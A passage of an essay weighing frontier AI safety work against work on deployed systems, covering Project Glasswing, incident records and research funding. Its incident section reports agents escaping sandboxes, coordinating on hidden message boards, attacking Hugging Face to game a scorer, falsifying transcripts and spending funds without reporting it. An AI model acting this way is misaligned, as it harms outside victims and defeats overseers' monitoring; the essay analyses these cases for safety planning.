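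If the developer uses a new model internally without telling anyone, outsiders lose that part of the lag. If it keeps quiet for the first two months of a four-month lag, the broker has two months left. An evaluator inside the company can make the lag more useful if the company lets her tell people outside it.

### Whether safeguards spread as well

Capabilities spread when other developers copy a method or train a similar model more cheaply. Safeguards can spread the same way, but each developer has to choose to add them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some won't, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. The French developer Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could "test and refine moderation" themselves. Even if one country requires safeguards, a developer elsewhere may not have to add them.

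Products that are kept on the developer's current model, such as a chatbot app, are the best case for frontier work, because their users probably get the new safety training long before criminals can download an equally capable model. People who use AI only through such a chatbot get safety improvements at least as soon as they get new capabilities.

The broker's pinned assistant gets the improvement only when its maker switches models. There is little public evidence on how long firms keep old versions, but a simple calculation shows what would matter. If half of the remaining products switch in every period of h months, the share still on the old model after t months is

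0.5^(t ÷ h)

If half of the products still pinned to an old model upgrade every six months, 63% are still on it after four months and 25% after a year. If half upgrade every two months, only 25% are still on it after four months. So if open-weight models are four months behind the frontier and upgrades happen at the slower rate, attackers will have the new capability before most pinned products have the new safeguards. The developer could shorten this delay by retiring old versions sooner, but the firms that pinned them would have to repeat their checks.

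A product pinned to an old model gets less safe as frontier models improve, even if nobody changes anything in it. The broker's assistant can do exactly what it could do a year ago, but the people attacking it can use this year's models to write and test their hidden instructions.

Frontier safety work protects downloaded copies least, because the developer cannot update them and users can cheaply remove many of their safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues add that a model can become public against its developer's wishes. Meta's Llama, for example, leaked online one week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

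Some frontier research could still make future open-weight models safer. Bengio and colleagues say that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release. They also want methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. A developer would have to apply either method before release. This gives funders a reason to support alignment and security research that open-weight developers will adopt, which may differ from the research a company needs for models on its own computers.

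### Project Glasswing

The largest test so far of whether defenders can use a buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release, but gave early access to organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

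Mythos found some very old flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers fixed both flaws.

Anthropic published an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came much more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

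The numbers have since grown a great deal. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that over 9,300 patches have been released, and notes that the data came from only 33 organisations. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws found. If every patch fixed one serious flaw, about 28 in every 100 serious flaws would be fixed, but some patches presumably fixed minor flaws or several at once. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times as high.

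Outsiders can check the open-source part in more detail. On a public dashboard updated on 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, including some that had not been independently checked, in 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws.

### What the patch counts measure

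Critics have called the project a failure because of the low number of patches. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the gap "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

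Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. The lower figure therefore understates progress, but even the higher one is only 12% of the flaws reported.

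At the pace of 629 fixes in seven months, maintainers would need about four years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports seem recent and some will turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Still, four years is much longer than a buffer of 4 to 12 months.

Not all the reported flaws are worth fixing quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and accepted only one, as low severity. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 later reports, accepted six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who receive many exaggerated reports may take longer to reach the serious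 ones, which can use up some of the time that early access was supposed to provide.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger looks overstated. But the low figure would fit about as well if the project were finding flaws before criminals do. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without the project.

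The project shows much more clearly where the delay is. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and patching to be what limits progress, and that outside experts agree that fixing flaws is still the hard part. The delay is smaller for firms that repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a tool running on one of Anthropic's publicly available models. A more capable model would not have sped up the volunteers much unless it also took over some of the checking and repair. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write patches.

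None of these counts covers installation. Anthropic's updates mention a "long lag" before users install patches but give no measured time, and the dashboard includes a warning that a released patch may not be widely installed. The industry's usual disclosure rule, which gives some idea of what people consider normal, is that researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, though this may leave out flaws still waiting for a patch. Adding 45 days for installation makes 59 days, about half of a four-month lag, not counting any wait for someone to check the report.

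A patch can also increase the danger for anyone slow to install it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack computers that still have it. AI makes this work faster and cheaper too.

Project Glasswing shows that frontier capability can help users of existing AI products even if those products don't change. The broker benefits if its computers run software that a partner has repaired, even if it never upgrades its assistant. But this benefit comes from using a frontier model, and would have been available even if no one had improved the model's alignment. Advocates of alignment research can't take much credit for it, except that a badly aligned model would have been risky to share with partners.

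### Hospitals, schools and small agencies

Critics of the buffer strategy can accept these successes and still object that a few months is far too short for most organisations. A hospital has to check that an update won't disrupt equipment its patients depend on. A school or a small public agency may have nobody whose job is to install updates. In a joint report, the security groups Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, as CyberScoop reported in June 2026.

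The small scale of early access supports the objection. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. In October it opened a broader programme to vetted security teams, but a school without a security team can't use it.

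The best reply is that schools don't need the model if their suppliers have it. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A supplier that updates its customers' software automatically can protect thousands of schools overnight. Automatic updates don't reach old systems that suppliers no longer maintain or equipment that staff must update by hand, and these are likely to be common in the places the critics worry about.

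Defenders can also choose measures that don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw. Anthropic, which calls the search for individual flaws a Sisyphean task, used Claude in a later project to look for parts of 25 open-source programs that outsiders could reach but didn't need to. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how the maintainers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers, then put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who had not yet logged in. This protects users from flaws in that code that nobody has found. Requiring a second proof of identity at login works similarly, and a school can start doing it without waiting for news about the next model.

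This weakens the objection to preparation in general, but it also weakens the case for studying the frontier first. If the most useful steps for a school are those security experts have recommended for years, the school mainly lacks money and staff, and another evaluation will not provide them. Frontier tests are more useful when they reveal something that would change the plan, such as an attack that gets around two-factor authentication, or when their results lead a government to pay for measures it has postponed.

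New models also keep arriving, so a slow organisation never catches up. Suppose a hospital takes 12 months to prepare for each new capability, the lag is four months, and nobody foresees the capability. The hospital is then exposed for eight months each time. Helping it prepare three months faster, forecasting each capability three months earlier, or delaying wide release by three months could each reduce this to five months. A delay or a forecast would help every hospital at once, but a delay works only if every developer with a comparable model observes it, and a forecast helps only if the hospital acts on it.

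## Where serious failures have arisen so far

Whether the next team belongs at a developer or at a firm like the broker also depends on where AI systems have gone wrong. The best-documented failures of 2026 began inside AI companies and testing bodies, in models running without the protections of their public versions. Failures in products are probably more numerous, but they are much less well documented.

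### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In many training environments, the company gave its agents no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent nevertheless left a note for other agents on a shared internal server on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. The behaviour began in training, weeks before it harmed anyone outside the company.

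The harm occurred in July, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could break into practice software. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that its products have. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. By 4 July the agents' traffic had disabled the shared server. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the evaluations without understanding that agents had been using it as a message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

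Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data.

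Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as written. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

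Hugging Face noticed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to the agents, which by then had administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

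OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a test designed afterwards, adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

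Both figures are OpenAI's, produced in hindsight, and checking them was not part of the investigators' task. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small. A monitor that reads transcripts might therefore work well on the July agents but less well on their successors.

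### Other failures before release

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. They actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

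The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

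Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but three models in three different scenarios are not enough to establish that. None of the victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Checking the network connections beforehand, or watching the runs as they happened, could have exposed the mistake much sooner. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

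The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

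An alert about unusual traffic exposed the agents on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut the runs down within an hour. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

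One failure before release is a case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and it examined internal files, credentials and aggregate figures. The case resembles a failure in ordinary use, but Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it happened "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI's models also entered systems of three other Australian agencies. The company says it found no access to individual patient records.

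OpenAI found the Australian activity in mid-August while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian prime minister made the Medicare case public on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra over the case. OpenAI has since restricted the network access of such agents and increased monitoring. Either measure might have limited the damage, and so might training the agent to report that it could not find the figures.

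Agents have also broken rules while doing routine programming work. On 26 June an internal OpenAI model, asked to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, spent test currency from someone else's account and did not mention this when it reported success. The currency had no real-world value, which the model gave as part of its justification. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the episode on 25 September. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another internal model that spent about an hour getting out of its restricted environment to post a result on GitHub, although its instructions were to post only on the company's internal chat.

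The harm in these two cases was trivial, but OpenAI has also reported more serious ones. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover or disclose them.

### Failures in ordinary use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI later wrote in its post-mortem that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that the formal test results looked good and none of the tests measured flattery. The fault arose in training, and a better evaluation would probably have caught it. Although the failure appeared in public use, it therefore supports safety work by the developer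 before release.

A case from July 2025 supports safety work on systems already in use. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and described it publicly. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones, which would have prevented the loss even though the agent ignored his instruction.

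In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The harm came from deliberate misuse, and the company could detect it because the attackers' requests passed through its service. It closed their accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done this if the attackers had used a downloaded model.

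Agents that people run for themselves can also cause trouble, and it may be hard to find out who is responsible. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh wrote his own account but did not know whose agent it was. Requiring a person to approve anything the agent published would probably have stopped the post.

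*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents of this kind more systematically. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had lasting memories, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a computer's command line. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause failures. The paper describes 11 cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished.

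The study was partway between an evaluation and ordinary use, because the accounts were real but the agents ran in a laboratory. It shows what can go wrong when anyone may talk to an agent with broad access, but not how often such failures happen, since some participants were looking for them. Many of the failures were about whom an agent should obey. Limiting an agent's permissions would reduce the damage, and better training might help it recognise its owner.

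### New models and outside victims

Sorting the cases by stage hides something that they share. Almost all the harm fell on people outside the organisation running the agent:

| Case | Stage | Model | Who was affected | Time before the responsible organisation understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Training, then evaluation | Mainly an unreleased research model | Another company | About ten weeks from the first message |
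| Anthropic's three incidents | Evaluation | Two named Claude models and an unreleased one | Three organisations | Up to about three months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Evaluation | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Software maintainers and other GitHub users | Three days |
| Australian websites | Training and evaluation | Internal OpenAI models | Four public bodies | About two months |
| Test currency | Internal use | Internal model of the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Another account holder | Three months |
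| Flattering ChatGPT | Public use | New version of GPT-4o | ChatGPT's users | Three days or less |
| Deleted database | Public use | Replit's agent | One customer | Days at most |

IST regards the July incidents as having reached deployment because the agents acted on systems in real use, but the agents were being run in evaluations at the time. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference matters when deciding where to put a team. A developer could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face at the start, but Hugging Face's own defences detected it first. The defence in AISI's case was also downstream, where a maintainer who knew nothing about the evaluation rejected the malicious code.

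The models in these cases were mostly new. According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in its test environment and given up. AISI's figures also differ a good deal between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have involved Mythos 5. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined.

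These figures support the argument that some failures appear first at the frontier, but they come from one very hard challenge, and of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped. More capable models may attempt more dangerous things and also be easier to train to stop in time. Nobody examines a typical two-year-old model in a small firm's software this closely, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe.

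### Alignment, security or a normal accident

People who agree on what happened in July disagree about what kind of failure it was, and each reading favours different work. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI's reviewers found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during one training run, and that the training had reinforced this. According to an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two colleagues, relayed in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), the scoring treated an agent that admitted defeat the same as one caught cheating, so an agent with an unsolvable task lost nothing by trying to cheat.

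Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised but took part anyway, while others read the same message board and refused. Access alone therefore did not determine what an agent would do. Better training might have made refusal more common.

Others see the failures mainly as lapses in basic security. IST found that in all three cases, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, some filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had for years raised concerns about weak internal security, including with executives and the board.

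Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in saying so, because a misconfigured network sounds less alarming than a misaligned model. But its explanation is fairly convincing for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising a real company. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what it believed.

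The two readings are compatible, because harm required both failures:

chance of harm = chance that agents attempt it × chance that nothing stops them

The two terms multiply, so halving either one halves the result, and it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the attack was due to alignment. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows how much changes to the surrounding system can do, but some of that reduction came from changing what the model was told, which works only if training has made it responsive to instructions. A funder needs to know which term another team could reduce at lower cost.

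A third reading draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote in 1984 that complex systems have "normal accidents", failures that even flawless management could not prevent. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies this idea to the attack on Hugging Face. It fits parts of the story well. Staff rebuilt a server to end an outage, and nobody foresaw that agents would set up a second message board and use it to organise an attack on another company.

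However, the attack cannot show that such accidents are unavoidable, because OpenAI's management was flawed. Its staff had seen the warning signs in May, and it had monitors that it had not switched on. Perrow also wanted people to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that fail in this way. FAI draws the more comfortable lesson that society may accept some accidents and learn from them.

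FAI's best evidence is what followed the Morris worm of 1988. Within weeks, the United States announced a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, but it began with four part-time workers, and the wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. FAI wants similar teams for AI agents to be set up sooner. This recommendation holds up even if better management would have prevented the July attack, because criminals will not report what their agents are doing.

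*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) rejects the idea of a rebellious AI, arguing that language models continue whatever story their context has begun and cannot reconsider whether the plan still makes sense. This describes the agents that attacked a company over a scoring check that did not exist, but not those that read the board and withdrew, or the Claude model that stopped when it saw that its target was real. And if an agent takes a hospital's records, the harm to the hospital is the same whether or not the agent has a general understanding of what it is doing.

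Narayanan and Kapoor revised their views after these incidents but still take them as a reason to invest first in safeguards around agents. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator who worked with METR called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### What incident counts leave out

Incident counts vary widely, so comparing the totals at each stage is an unreliable guide to where the team should go. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Financiarul, relaying Fortune, mentions more than 100 incidents of agents leaving their environments and attacking outside organisations. Even for the single AISI investigation, IST counted 17 unsanctioned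 actions, while AISI lists 19.

A more serious problem is that an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and then tells others:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

The record may overstate the share of incidents that happen at AI developers, because developers may be more likely than firms using AI to notice and disclose them. As an invented example, suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year, notice 60 and disclose 30, while firms using AI have 2,000, notice 100 and disclose 10. Developers would then account for three quarters of the recorded incidents but only about 5% of the actual ones. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had kept the transcripts, while many firms that use agents keep no comparable logs.

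The error can also go the other way, because outsiders see failures in public use more easily than failures in training. Millions of people saw ChatGPT flatter them, but nobody outside OpenAI could see its training runs. The company discovered several of its own incidents only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look back. A developer that looks hard for incidents will appear more dangerous than rivals that never look and so have nothing to disclose. METR therefore wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

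Public databases have the same gaps because they rely heavily on press coverage. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, for example, builds its entries from news reports. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a machine-written entry dated 1 September that covers events between April and July. Its summary follows what Anthropic disclosed. If Anthropic had disclosed nothing and the victims had still noticed nothing, there would probably be no entry. News outlets are also unlikely to report that a small firm's AI assistant sent a few files to the wrong customer.

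Rates are as hard to compare as counts. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic found break-ins in 0.004% of the runs it searched, a roughly 2,000-fold difference. AISI ran one very difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of runs in which internet access was only possible. Neither rate predicts how often the broker's assistant will misbehave, because the assistant has an easier job and fewer tools.

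Past harm is even weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 98% at the lower estimate and 81% at the higher. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 45% chance of being right after two years without a catastrophe. The risk may also be rising, which would make those years a less reliable guide to the next one.

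Near misses are more informative, because they show which protections held and how narrowly. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin was small and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. But near misses also have to be noticed, so a fall in reported incidents next year could mean either that developers have improved their safeguards or that their agents have become better at hiding what they do.

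## Where an extra unit of effort does most

A foundation with one more team to place needs to know how much harm that team would prevent by working on the next frontier model, and how much by working on systems already in use. This depends on how many people already work on each, how quickly the benefit of adding people declines, and whether the new team can get access to the systems it wants to study. Incident records cover some of the harm that AI systems have already done, but they don't show how much a new team would prevent.

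### What researchers publish

The most detailed count of current effort covers published papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them, or one in eight, as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A peer-reviewed version, published in IEEE Access in 2026, has the same counts.

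To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", which about half the papers contained. An OpenAI language model then rejected around two thirds of those and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or risks after deployment. The researchers split credit for joint papers among institutions by number of authors. By that measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety work was mostly, and increasingly, on alignment and testing.

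Strauss and colleagues separately searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They found 67 company papers (4% of company output) and 217 university papers (6% of university output). Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common protections in real products.

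The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) mistakenly describes 96% of companies' safety output as stopping before deployment. According to the study's own breakdown, roughly two in five of the papers found by the keyword search count as safety research, and those would make up about a sixth of the safety papers from companies and universities together. Some of these papers may not study real use, since a paper that mentions clinicians may only test a model on exam questions.

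The count also misses a lot of work. It stops in March 2025 and covers 11 institutions, and its search terms would not pick up most research on spam filters or software patching. The safety worker at the insurance broker publishes nothing, and a developer's monitoring staff may not either. Even comparing companies is difficult. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which also used a language model to sort developers' publications, cautions that a paper in DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on the front page of OpenAI's or Anthropic's website. Strauss and colleagues have good evidence that researchers publish little about AI systems in use, but their count can't show how many people protect those systems.

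Public figures on spending are even less complete. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had given $25 million by 2025 for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. It also planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Both programmes mainly support research on models. Spending on systems in use is harder to add up because most of it is probably in firms' ordinary security budgets, where nobody labels it AI safety.

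### Which research experts would fund

The two Open Philanthropy figures come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who also asked specialists which technical research deserves more money. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents rated only areas they knew, from a list of 105, on two five-point scales. Importance meant that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25:

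| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
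| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The first three areas are mostly frontier work, while monitoring agents helps both developers and firms like the broker. The last two scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such security engineering needs larger programmes lasting several years. They are judging what $10 million would do for a whole field of research, but the broker can still restrict its own assistant cheaply.

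The ranking is based on very few people's ratings. Only three respondents rated the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. If one of them had given importance a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. Nine respondents rated the monitoring of agents, so its place is somewhat more secure. Many respondents had written leading papers in the listed areas and may have favoured their own subjects.

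The survey also can't settle the choice between the two targets. It left out policy and defences far from the model, such as DNA screening, so respondents couldn't prefer them. Respondents judged importance by what would happen if researchers solved an entire area, while a foundation wants to know what the next $10 million would achieve. An area could score well because it is vital and progress is easy to measure, even if that progress prevents little harm.

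### Why neglect does not prove value

Strauss and colleagues consider the small number of papers on deployed systems a worrying gap. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about money when they say that alignment has received by far the most. Both observations matter, because the first people in a field usually take the easiest useful tasks and later arrivals get harder ones. But neglect affects only part of the calculation:

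harm prevented by one more team = harm the problem would otherwise cause × share of it that the team removes

A field can be neglected because the harm is small or because an extra team would remove almost none of it. For example, the first team to study how assistants leak files at small firms might find that no firm will share its logs. Some problems also need a minimum effort before anything works; a reporting scheme, for instance, is useless until many firms join. In those cases, the first team may achieve less than the tenth.

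A foundation's money adds less when someone else would have paid for the same work. If a foundation gives firms five security engineers and the firms cancel plans to hire three of their own, it has added only two. Funding can also replace money that a developer with billions of dollars in revenue would have spent itself. A foundation therefore does most good where a problem matters, progress is possible and nobody else has a strong reason to pay. Supporting volunteers who maintain widely used software is one likely case. Another is testing models for hidden abilities, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards.

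### A model of the best split

A small mathematical model can combine the size of each problem with the declining benefit of extra work. All its numbers are invented. Suppose there are 20 units of effort, with x going to frontier models and y to the installed base. The expected loss that remains is

F × e^(−0.05x) + B × e^(−0.2y), where x + y = 20

F is the expected loss from frontier models if nobody works on them, and B is the same for the installed base. Both include severity, so a 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts as 100. Each unit of work removes about 5% of the remaining loss if spent on frontier models and about 18% if spent on the installed base. Work on the installed base is therefore more productive at first, but its returns diminish faster.

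At the best split, the last unit prevents the same loss on each side. If it didn't, moving some effort across would help. The condition is

0.05F × e^(−0.05x) = 0.2B × e^(−0.2y)

Substituting y = 20 − x and solving gives

x = 16 + 4 × ln(F ÷ 4B)

If F is 100 and B is 20, about 16.9 of the 20 units of effort should go to the frontier and 3.1 to systems already in use. If F is 10 and B is still 20, the split is about 7.7 and 12.3. Two people whose estimates of the danger from frontier models differ tenfold should therefore disagree about where to put nearly half the effort, but both should put some into each.

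The model so far assumes that frontier work does nothing for systems in use. Suppose instead that each unit of frontier work also does a quarter of a unit's work on the installed base, so that y + 0.25x replaces y in the second term. This moves effort towards the frontier:

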